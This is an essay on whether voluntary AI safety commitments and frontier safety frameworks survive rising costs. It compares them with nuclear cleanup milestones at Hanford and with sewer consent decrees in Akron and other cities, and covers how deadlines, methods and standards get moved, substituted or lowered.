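# Do voluntary AI safety commitments survive when meeting them becomes expensive?

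## What it means for a costly promise to survive

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that builds advanced AI models to take certain precautions as the models become more dangerous, and sometimes to hold a model back. No law required such promises when companies began making them in 2023. The promises address large dangers, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or one that speeds up AI research until people can no longer keep a check on it.

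Most of the detail is in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which model abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research institute GovAI. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores all twelve, defines them as policies for finding, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. That definition fits most of them, but Nvidia's and Cohere's also deal with more everyday harms such as discriminatory outputs, as the evaluation nonprofit METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025).

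Developers made many of these promises about models that did not yet exist, so the promises were easy to make. Keeping them is harder once the models exist and the expense is greater than anyone had planned for.

### How an if-then commitment works

The central promises in a safety framework are conditional. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the fullest plain account of the idea, with a worked example about advice on making weapons.

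The example starts with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers the safeguards. It involves a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no expertise in chemistry or biology. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of making and releasing a weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale.

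Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed the threshold, since that would mean releasing a weapon. Testers can instead ask novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help. More often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper. If it does badly on questions that are easier than the real task, it is probably far from the threshold. A good score means only that testers can no longer rule out that the model has crossed it. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

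The safeguards in the example cover both misuse and theft of the model. The developer may offer the model only with protections that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice from it. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse such requests. To check the protections against misuse, the developer can hire a "red team" to try to break them.

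Finally, a developer that cannot yet provide these safeguards pauses. It does not release the model, or even store it, until the safeguards are in place. In practice, that probably means stopping development once the warning signs appear.

Under this design, nothing falls due until a model nears the threshold, so someone who expects the danger next year and someone who expects it never can both accept the same promise. But this also means that a developer signs without knowing how much the promise will cost to keep. In 2024 no one knew how to make a model refuse dangerous requests reliably without making it refuse nearly everything, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that nobody could guarantee a solution by any particular date. The expense is also likely to come at an awkward time, because a model able to tutor a novice in weapons-making will tend to be good at many things that customers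 want to pay for. In 2024 the best models seemed nowhere near the threshold, but by early 2026 Anthropic already had safeguards of roughly this kind in operation.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Governments have gathered developers' promises into a common document several times. The first major set came on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, contains eight promises: to test systems before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish systems' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration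 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that made the same promises that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024.

None of the eight promises companies made to the White House is conditional, and none sets a level of protection or a date, so it is hard to tell when a company has broken one. Taken literally, a promise to invest in cybersecurity is kept by almost any investment. To score the companies, Wang, Huang and colleagues had to break the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average company could show public evidence for 54% of them. The White House had set up no monitoring or penalties.

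The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, come much closer to the if-then form. In the text, which AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agrees to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how it will stay below them, and to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If no safeguard can reduce the risk enough, the signatory agrees to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Sixteen organisations signed at the start, and four more had joined by the end of 2025. The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea;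 Zhipu.ai from China; and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

The commitment is strongly worded, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have passed them. The signatories may also change their approach, provided they tell the public and give reasons. Much of what they promised at Seoul was to write commitments of their own, and these vary. By METR's count in December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Anthropic's framework included both, but the company dropped its promise to pause two months later.

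### What keeping a promise costs

A safeguard can burden a developer in three ways. First, the developer may have to spend money on engineers to protect the weights, staff to watch for misuse, and computing power for the filters. By 2024, Anthropic was already saying that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have the next level of safeguards ready in time. Second, safeguards can cause delays. A finished model earns nothing until its safeguards are ready, and a training run that starts late produces a late model. Third, competitors may take customers, the best researchers and the technical lead in the meantime.

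Losing ground to competitors matters most to an AI developer and is the main reason that delay is expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The essay also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks can therefore be a large share of a company's lead.

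Employees describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. The forecaster and commentator Peter Wildeford compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025). The companies would all be better off if they were all careful, but a company can move faster and spend less by cutting corners while its rivals are careful, so each is tempted to do so first.

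In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others pressed on, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. On this view, losing ground to rivals harms the public as well as shareholders. The argument may well be right, but it also lets a company give up a safety promise in the name of safety, and a company that has to explain a dropped safeguard is more likely to blame competition than expense. Most of the evidence that safety promises hurt companies mainly by letting rivals get ahead comes from people inside the companies. That claim would be more secure if developers published what their safeguards cost, so that outsiders could weigh the expense against the effect of competition.

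Some developers have tried to deal with the problem in advance by writing an escape clause into the promise. This lets them relax the promise under stated conditions, typically when a rival that has not accepted such limits is about to build a more capable model. The Carnegie Endowment recommended escape clauses for early commitments so that responsible companies would not handicap themselves.

### Five things that can happen to a promise

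Suppose a developer, Larch, has a new model that is over the threshold for weapons advice. In January, Larch promises that by 1 July it will have filters that can stop a hired team of testers from getting usable advice for 100 hours, and that it will not release the model before then. The promise has a standard (100 hours), a schedule (1 July) and a method (filters). By May, the filters stop the testers for only 20 hours, the work is over budget, and a competitor has just released a similar model. Larch now has five options.

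| Outcome | What Larch does | Standard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Spends more, passes the test by 1 July, then releases the model | 100 hours |
| Postponed | Moves the date to 1 October and holds the model back until it passes | 100 hours |
| Substituted | Gives up on filters and retrains the model to remove the dangerous knowledge; testers still get nothing in 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Lowered | Changes the test to 20 hours and releases the model in July | 20 hours |
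| Withdrawn | Deletes the promise and releases the model with whatever filters it has | None |

A promise survives if its maker keeps the original standard and meets it, even if the date or method changes. By that definition, Larch's promise survives in the first three rows of the table and fails in the last two. In a real case from early 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports that the company cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

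The requirement about conduct is there because a company can leave its published promise unchanged and ignore it. If Larch releases the model in July with 20-hour filters, it has lowered the standard even if it never edits the promise. Invoking an escape clause also lowers the standard, because it weakens the protection. The company may not have been dishonest, though, since it announced the condition beforehand.

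Postponement is harder to judge. In the table, Larch delays the model along with the filters, so nobody is exposed to the unfiltered model in the meantime. It could instead release the model in July and add the filters in October. Larch might call this a change of date too, but its conduct would fall short of the standard for three months, and the promise would not have survived during that time. Environmental cleanups usually involve this second kind of delay, because the pollution is already in the ground or the river while the work runs late. Judging a postponed promise therefore requires knowing what happens during the wait.

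Substitution depends on someone judging that the new method protects as well as the old one. If Larch is the only judge, a substitution can hide a lowering. Larch could also avoid all five outcomes by never admitting that the model crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this problem as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy, because a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so triggers very costly safeguards or a pause. To an outsider, the promise would then look intact because its condition would appear never to have been met.

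### Why environmental records are useful

The oldest safety frameworks are three years old, and companies have not yet had to meet most of the expensive provisions in them. Environmental regulators, by contrast, have spent decades holding cities, companies and government departments to promises that took years to carry out and often cost far more than planned. Three legal arrangements come up repeatedly in the records they kept.

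A consent decree is a settlement between a regulator and an alleged violator that a court approves and can enforce. A city whose sewers overflow into a river might agree to rebuild them over twenty years instead of going to trial. If it later wants more time, it generally has to persuade the regulator, and also the judge if the change is major.

A compliance agreement is a negotiated, usually enforceable document that sets out how and by when a party will meet environmental law. It typically consists of milestones, which are tasks with deadlines, such as finishing a survey by March or emptying a tank by the following year. The parties can alter a milestone through a modification, a formal change made after the agreement takes effect.

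A variance is an authority's permission for one party to fall short of a rule that still binds everyone else. A factory that cannot get its pollution controls in time might apply for one. The authority, not the factory, decides whether to grant it, usually for a limited period and with conditions attached.

When someone changes one of these arrangements, there is normally a record of who asked, what reason they gave and who agreed. A reader can check whether the change moved a date, altered a method or lowered the standard itself. An AI developer can revise its framework by posting a new version, though the Seoul signatories promised to explain such changes publicly.

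Most of these environmental promises were legally binding, however, while most of the AI promises were not when they were first made. A city that defies a consent decree can face penalties and a judge's order. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024), an AI company could violate its own framework without serious repercussions. Wildeford is a little more hopeful, since a company that backs out may face public anger or new regulation, and courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies normally do. The distinction between voluntary and binding promises is also becoming less clear. Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy a voluntary framework, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Even so, the environmental promises that held may have done so because a court could enforce them,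 which would limit what they can teach about promises without that enforcement. A smaller group of environmental pledges, including industry programmes and corporate climate targets, also had no outside enforcer, and these resemble the AI promises more closely.

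## Deadlines moved before they are missed: nuclear cleanup agreements

The US Department of Energy has to clean up the places where the government made nuclear weapons during the Second World War and the Cold War. Since the 1980s it has signed dozens of agreements with regulators about what it will do at each site and by when. Much of the work has gone more slowly and cost far more than planned, yet the department has officially missed very few deadlines, mostly because it moves them before they arrive.

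A party that misses a deadline is in breach. If it and the regulator agree on a later date beforehand, there is no breach, although the work may be finished just as late. This difference determines whether anyone pays a penalty and affects what outsiders can find out later, because breaches are recorded but renegotiated deadlines may not be.

### Who signs, and what a missed date costs

For the most badly contaminated federal sites, the Superfund law requires the department to sign an agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that sets a cleanup method and schedule. The state usually signs too. States can also issue orders under hazardous waste law, and some have sued the department and obtained court-ordered settlements. The milestones in these documents range from filing a report to finishing a treatment plant. Dates for enforceable milestones are mandatory, but generally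 only if Congress provides the money.

When the department misses a milestone, regulators can fine it, make it do extra work or take it to court, but they have seldom done so. *Waste Cleanup* (2002), a review of the agreements by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that regulators had taken enforcement action only 13 times since 1988. The department had paid $1.8 million in cash and accepted about $4 million in other penalties. It was spending at least $6 billion a year on the cleanup, so fines of that size are unlikely to have influenced its plans.

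A different kind of threat worked in Idaho. Under a court-ordered settlement, the department had to prepare about 15,000 barrels of radioactive waste for shipment out of the state by the end of 2002. Its inspector general calculated that it could save about $66 million by waiting for a new treatment plant and missing the deadline. There was no fine for missing it, but the state could then have stopped the department from sending spent nuclear fuel to Idaho for storage. The department chose the more expensive option and kept to the deadline. This is one case, but it suggests that an organization can be made to meet an expensive deadline when the regulator controls something it needs.

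### What the auditors found in 2019

For GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2019), auditors collected all 72 agreements at the department's 16 remaining cleanup sites and studied four sites closely: Hanford in Washington, Savannah River in South Carolina, Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Idaho laboratory. GAO chose these four for variety, so its findings there may not apply to the other twelve. The auditors interviewed officials and compared lists of milestones. They also compared the cleanup plan that the department sent to Congress in 2012 with the one from 2017.

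For fiscal years 2018 to 2020, the department's headquarters counted 135 milestones at the four sites, but the sites counted 307. Headquarters focused mainly on tasks that removed or treated waste, while some sites also counted paperwork.

Officials at all four sites told GAO that they commonly renegotiated dates before missing them. At Savannah River, neither the department's staff nor the state's could recall a missed milestone among thousands. Hanford had completed more than 1,300 milestones since 1989 and missed 62. But nobody could say how many times the dates had moved. Once a regulator agreed to a new date, the sites had to meet only that one.

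GAO got round this by looking for tasks that appeared under the same name in both plans. It found 14 whose dates had moved, and the 2017 plan gave no hint that any of them was late. Three show the scale:

| Task | Date in 2012 plan | Date in 2017 plan | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford: substantially finish building the low-activity waste plant | 31 December 2014 | 31 December 2020 | 6 years |
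| Hanford: finish removing sludge from a fuel storage basin | 30 September 2015 | 31 December 2019 | 4 years 3 months |
| Savannah River: issue the cleanup decision for one area | 6 December 2016 | 30 June 2019 | Nearly 2 years 7 months |

When the department published its 2012 plan that September, the first Hanford deadline was 27 months away. In August 2017, almost five years later, it was 40 months away. Yet the 2012 plan listed only four of its 218 milestones as at risk, and the 2017 plan only one of 154. GAO may have missed other postponements because it could not match tasks whose names had changed.

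Nobody at headquarters or the four sites had studied why dates kept slipping. Headquarters officials said the department's rules on such analysis covered contract schedules, not regulatory milestones. GAO worried that without this analysis, the department and its regulators would keep setting dates that nobody could meet.

The department replied that regulators had to approve each change and that some changes were not its fault. Both points are fair. A regulator's consent makes a new date legitimate, and a later date is sometimes sensible, but Congress still could not see how late the work was.

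The older audit shows how good a record can look under these conditions. By December 2001 the department had completed 4,558 of 7,186 milestones, about 80% of them by the original date. Regulators had approved 93% of its 1,413 requests to change a milestone. GAO nevertheless called the number of completed milestones a poor measure of progress. At the six largest sites, 73% of the completed milestones were administrative, such as obtaining a permit. Some agreements kept gaining milestones, so there was no fixed total to measure against. The most difficult work was still to come, with about two-thirds of the estimated $220 billion cost falling after 2006.

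In 2019, Savannah River officials could not remember a missed milestone. When GAO counted in 2002, the site had finished 556 milestones, 264 of them (47%) by the original date. Both can be true because a late task with an agreed extension does not count as missed.

According to GAO, the department has since carried out three of its four 2019 recommendations. New procedures in 2021 defined a milestone and required sites to report original dates alongside current ones. The department also analysed dozens of delayed, missed or cancelled milestones at two sites. It decided that doing the same elsewhere would be "time consuming and potentially infeasible", and chose instead to review the reasons for changes each year. The fourth recommendation, still open in June 2025, was to send Congress an annual report giving the original and current date of every milestone.

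### Hanford

Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons and has about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks. Its main cleanup agreement, the Tri-Party Agreement of 1989, is between the Energy Department, the EPA and Washington State's Department of Ecology. The plan is to build a plant that turns the tank waste into glass, which holds radioactive material in place for a very long time. The plant has one part for "low-activity" waste and another for the far more dangerous "high-level" waste.

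The department missed a July 2001 deadline to start building the plant. Regulators fined it $5,000 for the first week and $10,000 for each week after that, but said they would cancel the fine if the department met a new date. The state later sued over other missed milestones, and in October 2010 a federal court approved a consent decree covering the plant. After a contested hearing, the court changed the decree in 2016, giving the department until the end of 2033 to start treating radioactive waste in the full plant and until the end of 2036 to reach initial operations.

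Those dates were soon in doubt as well. In 2018 the Army Corps of Engineers reported that the key deadlines would be difficult to meet even with large increases in funding over many years. In September 2019 the department warned the state of a "serious risk" that it would miss ten milestones, largely because of soaring cost estimates. More than 100 mediation sessions followed. In the Washington Department of Ecology and U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint Motion to Modify Consent Decree* (2025), the parties kept every threatened date but noted with asterisks that they expect to change them. They will negotiate a new date for starting up the high-level part after the department submits a detailed schedule in 2028.

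An asterisk is better than silence because it keeps the old date in view and admits the doubt, but it is easily dropped. Washington Department of Ecology's *State of Washington, federal agencies finalize agreement on future of tank waste* (2025), the state's announcement of the final deal, listed "maintaining existing timeframes" for both kinds of waste among the highlights. It gave 2033 for high-level waste and left out the asterisk. Even the motion gives only the deadlines from 2016. A reader who wants the 2010 deadlines has to find the first decree, which is still in the court's file.

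The parties moved other deadlines openly. The department had to empty two badly deteriorated tanks by May 2028. It now has until December 2040, unless it chooses to empty other tanks instead. A much bigger change concerned the 149 older single-shell tanks, which are prone to leaks and which the department was supposed to empty by 2040. The Spokesman-Review reported that this was unachievable and that the proposed deal would have 49 empty by then. The department would empty the other 100 later, and waste could keep leaking from them in the meantime.

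Smaller changes follow the same pattern. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Enter Consent Decree Milestone Extension* (2024) gave the department about four more months to begin trial runs of the low-activity plant. The department reported success on 21 November 2024, eight days before the new deadline but months after the old one. It also had until the end of 2025 to decide where to turn some tank waste into grout, a cement-like solid. On a change form, the U.S. Department of Energy and the state moved this deadline to 1 July 2026 under a clause that accepts any reason the parties agree on. In June 2026, the state was still waiting for the decision, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *OHCB June 2026 Ecology agency update* (2026).

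The work has continued, however. The low-activity plant finished its trial runs with real waste in October 2025, and by late June 2026 it had treated 125,234 gallons (Beaver, 2026, *DOE pushes dual-path Hanford cleanup plan*). That is about 0.2% of what is in the tanks.

A lack of money is a large part of the problem. Congress gave Hanford a record $3.35 billion for fiscal year 2026, but the state estimated that meeting every obligation would cost $6.15 billion, according to *March 2026- Agency Update* (Holbrook and Miller, 2026). Such estimates are not firm. In 2002 the Hanford office in charge of the tanks gave GAO two estimates of a single year's compliance cost, $987 million if it got the budget it wanted and $685 million if it got the budget it expected.

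GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) also puts the cost of treating Hanford's tank waste at $177 billion, with completion in 2079. That is $68 billion more and ten years later than in GAO's 2022 report. The cost of the treatment plant stands at $18.5 billion, up $1.7 billion, and building and starting up its high-level part could add as much as $14 billion. The $177 billion figure leaves out the 2024 settlement, which officials expect to lower it. Officials also say they already knew about the increases and had told Congress. GAO could not easily settle such points, because headquarters and the sites disagreed about the historical cost or schedule of four of the 13 activities it examined. GAO noted that the department was still loading old records into its new database in June 2026.

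Cost is now a reason to change the cleanup method as well as the deadlines. The Energy Department wants to grout some of the tank waste that it had planned to turn into glass. Its officials told Beaver that grout costs $50 to $100 a gallon, against $1,200 or more for glass, and argued that without grout the department would struggle to meet its legal deadlines for emptying tanks. The state has already accepted grout for waste from 22 tanks and for the plant's by-products, but it opposes the wider use because, it says, the plan would not treat any additional waste. Hanford Challenge, a watchdog group, objects that long-lived radioactive atoms leach out of grout over time. The department says it removes more than 99% of the radioactivity before grouting.

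Replacing glass with grout would lower the standard unless grout protects people equally well. The department cannot settle that question alone. It asked the state for the necessary permit changes in August 2026 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Hanford Requests State Support for Accelerated Nuclear Cleanup*, 2026). The state decides after a comment period that ran until 9 October (Washington Department of Ecology, *Dual Path Approach in the 200 East Area, class 3 permit modification*, 2026).

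### Keeping the first version of an AI framework

A record of kept promises means little unless someone has preserved the original version of each promise. Companies can also revise AI frameworks before they miss a commitment, usually without a regulator approving each change. A company that loosens a safeguard a month before its model reaches the threshold has broken no commitment, and its conduct will match its current framework.

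Anyone tracking these documents therefore needs a dated copy of every version, so they can compare the latest one with the first as well as with the one before it. Suppose Larch, the developer in the earlier example, cuts its 100-hour filter test to 80 hours, then to 60, then to 40. Each revision looks modest, but together they remove 60 of the 100 hours of testing the company promised.

The copies are useful only if the tracker follows what each promise requires, whatever it is called. GAO lost track of any cleanup task that was renamed. A company can cause the opposite problem by keeping a name but changing what it covers, as Anthropic has done with some of its thresholds. For each commitment, the tracker should record the model ability that triggers it, the level of protection, the date and the method, and log every change with the reason given and who approved it. Noting how close the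 company's models were to the threshold at the time also helps, because a change made under pressure deserves more suspicion than one made years ahead.

Simply counting kept promises would repeat the mistake that GAO described in 2002, when most of the completed milestones were paperwork. Publishing a report on a model is much easier than protecting its weights against a determined thief, so a score that counts them equally will overstate how well the company has done. Laws now require some developers to publish changes to their frameworks, which makes tracking easier, but a published change is of little use to a reader who no longer has the original version.

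## When higher costs excuse a party from a court-approved deal: sewer consent decrees

Many older American cities have combined sewers, which carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes. In a heavy storm the pipes fill faster than the treatment plant can empty them, and the excess flows untreated into the nearest river. The federal government has sued cities over these overflows under the Clean Water Act, and many of these cases have ended in consent decrees that commit a city to years of construction.

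The Energy Department could usually move a cleanup deadline by agreeing on a new one with its regulators. Cities have a harder time because a judge must approve any major change to a sewer decree. If the government opposes the change, the judge must decide whether it is justified and explain why, so these cases show which extra costs courts accept as an excuse.

### The legal test

A consent decree is a court judgment. A city that wants to change one over the government's objection therefore has to rely on Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lists the grounds on which a court may release someone from a judgment. Rule 60(b)(5) allows this when it is "no longer equitable" for the judgment to go on applying. The Supreme Court explained what that means for decrees in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), after a Boston sheriff asked to put two inmates in cells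 that a decree had reserved for one. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *United States of America v. City of Akron* (2024), a ruling on the sewers of Akron, Ohio, Judge John Adams applied the test step by step:

1. The party asking for the change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. Higher cost can qualify if it makes compliance "substantially more onerous". So can an unforeseen obstacle that makes the decree unworkable, or proof that enforcing it unchanged would harm the public.
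2. Ordinarily, the party must not have anticipated the change when it signed. A party that saw the trouble coming has a heavy burden. It must convince the court that it signed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and still deserves relief.
3. The new terms must be "suitably tailored" to what changed. A modification that would fundamentally alter the original bargain fails this step.

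The Supreme Court added that a party cannot get out of a decree just because the terms are no longer convenient. The federal appeals court that covers Ohio uses even stricter language, calling a change made without every party's consent a "signal event".

The test is much easier to meet when the city and the government agree on a change. In *United States v. City of Akron* (2023), an earlier order in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio asked whether an agreed amendment was fair, adequate, reasonable and in the public interest. The Justice Department files the proposed change with the court and publishes a notice inviting public comment, as it did for Columbia, South Carolina, in its *Notice of Lodging of Proposed Material Modification of Consent Decree* (2026). It considers any comments before asking the judge to approve the change.

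Suppose that Larch's promise in the earlier example had been a decree, and that Larch asked a judge to cut the test from 100 hours to 20 because the work was over budget and a competitor had released a similar model. The overspending might pass the first step if it were large enough. The competitor's release would probably fail the second, because Larch knew when it signed that it had competitors. Difficulty building the filters on time would probably fail it too, at least if Larch made the promise after the Carnegie Endowment's public warning in 2024. Even if a judge accepted Larch's excuses, cutting the test to 20 hours would go further than necessary, because Larch could release the model later instead.

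### Akron's promise of zero overflows

The federal government sued Akron in February 2009, and the state of Ohio later joined the case. According to the Department of Justice's *City of Akron, Ohio, Agrees to Improve Sewer System*, the governments alleged that the city was releasing more than a billion gallons of untreated sewage and wastewater a year into the Cuyahoga River and the waters that feed it. They also alleged that sewage had escaped into people's homes and property several hundred times in seven years. Akron did not admit the violations. In the decree, the city said it had spent more than $53 million on its sewers since 1993 (Department of Justice, 2014).

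The decree set an unusually high standard, which a court-appointed expert called "extraordinary". In October 2010 Akron offered a plan that would have allowed 12 overflows a year, and the EPA rejected it. In March 2011 Judge Adams refused to approve the first version of the decree, mainly because it had no schedule for the work. The version he approved in January 2014 included a schedule and required that no untreated sewage overflow in a typical year. He and the EPA insisted on zero because every overflow reached a sensitive area leading to Cuyahoga Valley National Park.

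Akron has asked to change the decree four times:

| Ruling | What Akron wanted | Government's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Do two jobs at the treatment works in a different order, and use another method to deal with weaknesses in a main sewer | Agreed | Approved |
| December 2019 | Install a different treatment process, and replace some storage basins with green infrastructure and larger sewer capacity | Agreed | Approved |
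| November 2023 | Build a smaller tunnel, and separate the combined sewers in one area | Agreed | Approved |
| March 2024 | Drop the last treatment plant | Opposed | Refused |

Akron says the first three changes saved more than $200 million. All three replaced methods while keeping the promised standard of zero untreated overflows.

The fourth request concerned the last of the decree's 26 projects, a plant to treat the stormwater and sewage that spill from one of the city's storage tunnels. Akron had estimated that the plant would cost $56 million, in 2010 dollars, but by 2023 the estimate was $209 million. Meanwhile, the other projects had worked better than expected, and the city now predicted three overflows a year from the tunnel, totalling about 100 million gallons, down from an earlier prediction of seven totalling about 191 million. Without the plant, those 100 million gallons would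 flow into the national park every year.

In place of the plant, Akron offered to help pay for a new sewer system in the village of Peninsula, repairs to the system in Lakemore and a groundwater study at Springfield Lake. It also offered to empty the tunnel faster and disinfect some of the flow at an existing storage site. With those last two measures, more than 62 million gallons a year would still have escaped untreated.

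### Why the judge refused

Judge Adams first considered Akron's claim that better sewers had made the plant unnecessary. Akron called the 91-million-gallon improvement a significant change in circumstances, but it also argued that treating the remaining 100 million gallons would bring almost no benefit. Adams wrote that both could not be true, because if 100 million gallons hardly matter, neither do 91 million.

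This does not fully answer the city's argument. On Akron's figures, the plant would have cost about 29 cents per gallon of yearly overflow treated when the city first priced it, and about $2.09 by 2023. A plant worth building at the first price may not be worth building at seven times that price. The judge's better answer was that Akron had promised zero overflows, not a cost-effective number, and had done so after the government rejected a plan that allowed some. The city also argued that three overflows a year would satisfy the EPA's general policy on combined sewers. The EPA disagreed and the judge sided with the agency, but he thought the question irrelevant because Akron had agreed to do more than the minimum.

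The judge then considered the cost. Akron had shown that the estimate rose by $153 million, but not why. It gave no figure for ordinary inflation since 2010 and did not say whether labour or materials had caused the rest, so the judge could not separate the expected part of the increase from the unexpected part. The new estimate also relied on the old prediction of seven overflows, which the city said was out of date. The cost would have had to grow by nearly 11% a year for 13 years to reach $209 million by 2023. Ordinary inflation probably cannot explain all of that growth, so some of it may have been unexpected. But the burden was on the city, and its filings did not identify an unexpected cause.

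The decree also had a force majeure clause, which listed the kinds of outside events that would excuse the city from performing and excluded Akron's "financial inability to perform any obligation". Akron was not relying on the clause, but the judge, citing an earlier decision about the engine maker Caterpillar, took it as evidence that both sides had thought about rising costs when they signed. The judge therefore treated the increase as foreseen, and the request failed the second step of the test. This reading is strict, because a city that can pay four times the estimate but thinks the money wasted is not unable to pay. If a clause like this always settled the matter, higher cost would seldom count as a changed circumstance, although the Supreme Court said it could.

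AI companies could apply the same drafting lesson by stating in their safety frameworks that neither expense nor a competitor's release is a reason to relax a safeguard. A developer that later cited either reason would have to explain why it had ruled it out beforehand. Escape clauses like those the Carnegie Endowment recommended do the opposite by excusing in advance the cost that developers fear most.

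The judge's last point about money was that the decree as a whole had become cheaper. Even if the full $153 million counted as a surprise, the three earlier amendments had saved more than $200 million, and he thought the total was the only fair measure because the city had been budgeting for all of the work since 2011. This seems right in principle, since otherwise a city could keep every saving and go to court over every overrun. His calculation is less secure, because he compared the savings with the overrun on one plant without accounting for whether other projects also cost more than planned. The city now puts the plant's cost at $265 million, which is $209 million more than the first estimate and about as much as the amendments saved.

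The judge found no significant change, so he did not need to reach the third step, but he did so anyway. The projects in Peninsula, Lakemore and Springfield Lake would have done nothing about Akron's own overflows, and Ohio had already ordered the work in Peninsula and Lakemore. The court could not have enforced the offers, because they had no firm criteria or dates and depended on communities that were not parties to the decree. Akron was therefore asking to meet a lower standard rather than to meet the same standard by a different method.

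### The plant that Akron has not built

The government won in court in March 2024, but the ruling did not get the plant built. Akron said afterward that it would have to raise bills by 23% at once. The city appealed and asked to delay construction in the meantime. Judge Adams refused, Signal Akron reported, and the city had not started building by then. In October 2025 the appeal was in mediation, and city officials expected an answer by the end of the year, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Akron moving forward with sewer rate increase. Will it drain your wallet?* (2025).

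How the appeal ended is unclear, but by early 2026 Akron had found an alternative to the $265 million plant. Signal Akron's *Akron could save hundreds of millions* describes a draft change to the city's state discharge permit, which Ohio's environmental agency issued for public comment. Under the draft, Akron would instead spend about $30 million upgrading the Cuyahoga Street storage facility, where it had offered to add disinfection in its failed request. Mayor Shammas Malik said the city had used modelling to show the state that it would meet its water quality standards.

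The state's permit is separate from the federal decree, however, and the district court would still have to approve the change. Meeting the state's water quality standards is also not the same as releasing no untreated sewage in a typical year. If the upgrade leaves some overflows untreated and the court accepts it, Akron's standard will have been lowered because a regulator changed its mind, after rising costs had failed to lower it. If the upgrade does eliminate untreated overflows, it will be another substitution, made at very low cost.

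### What gave way in other cities

Akron won every change that the government supported and lost the one that the government opposed. In Fort Smith, Arkansas, the court similarly refused the city's own request to change its sewer decree in 2021, but in July 2026 it approved an extension of eleven and a half years that the city and the government had agreed on. Contested requests can succeed, as when a court moved the Hanford deadlines in 2016 after a contested hearing. But a city does much better if its regulator supports the change, and it usually has to offer something to get that support.

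Youngstown, Ohio, asked the court to let it build a smaller plant in place of one able to treat 100 million gallons a day for its largest source of overflows. The Department of Justice filing in the case lists the larger plant as one of three projects the city had to complete. The other two were maintaining its main treatment works at 80 million gallons a day and building a new sewer to stop overflows into Mill Creek, in a city park, in any storm up to the size expected about once in five years.

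The two sides then settled, and the government lodged the deal with the court on 6 June 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice of Lodging of Proposed Consent Decree Amendment* (2025). Youngstown got its smaller plant in return for an earlier deadline for that plant and a shorter schedule for the park sewer. The government also gave the city credit for a project, costing about $10.5 million, that diverts 35.5 million gallons of combined sewage a year. The judge approved the deal that autumn, as reported in The Vindicator's *Judge finalizes city's wastewater project agreement* (2025).

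It is harder to tell whether Youngstown's standard survived than it was for Akron's first three amendments. A smaller plant may let more sewage through at the city's worst outfall, and some of the gains the government accepted in exchange are elsewhere in the system. Akron's judge had rejected a broadly similar trade, but much of Akron's offer was money for its neighbours, whereas Youngstown's gains were in its own sewers, under a decree that the court could enforce.

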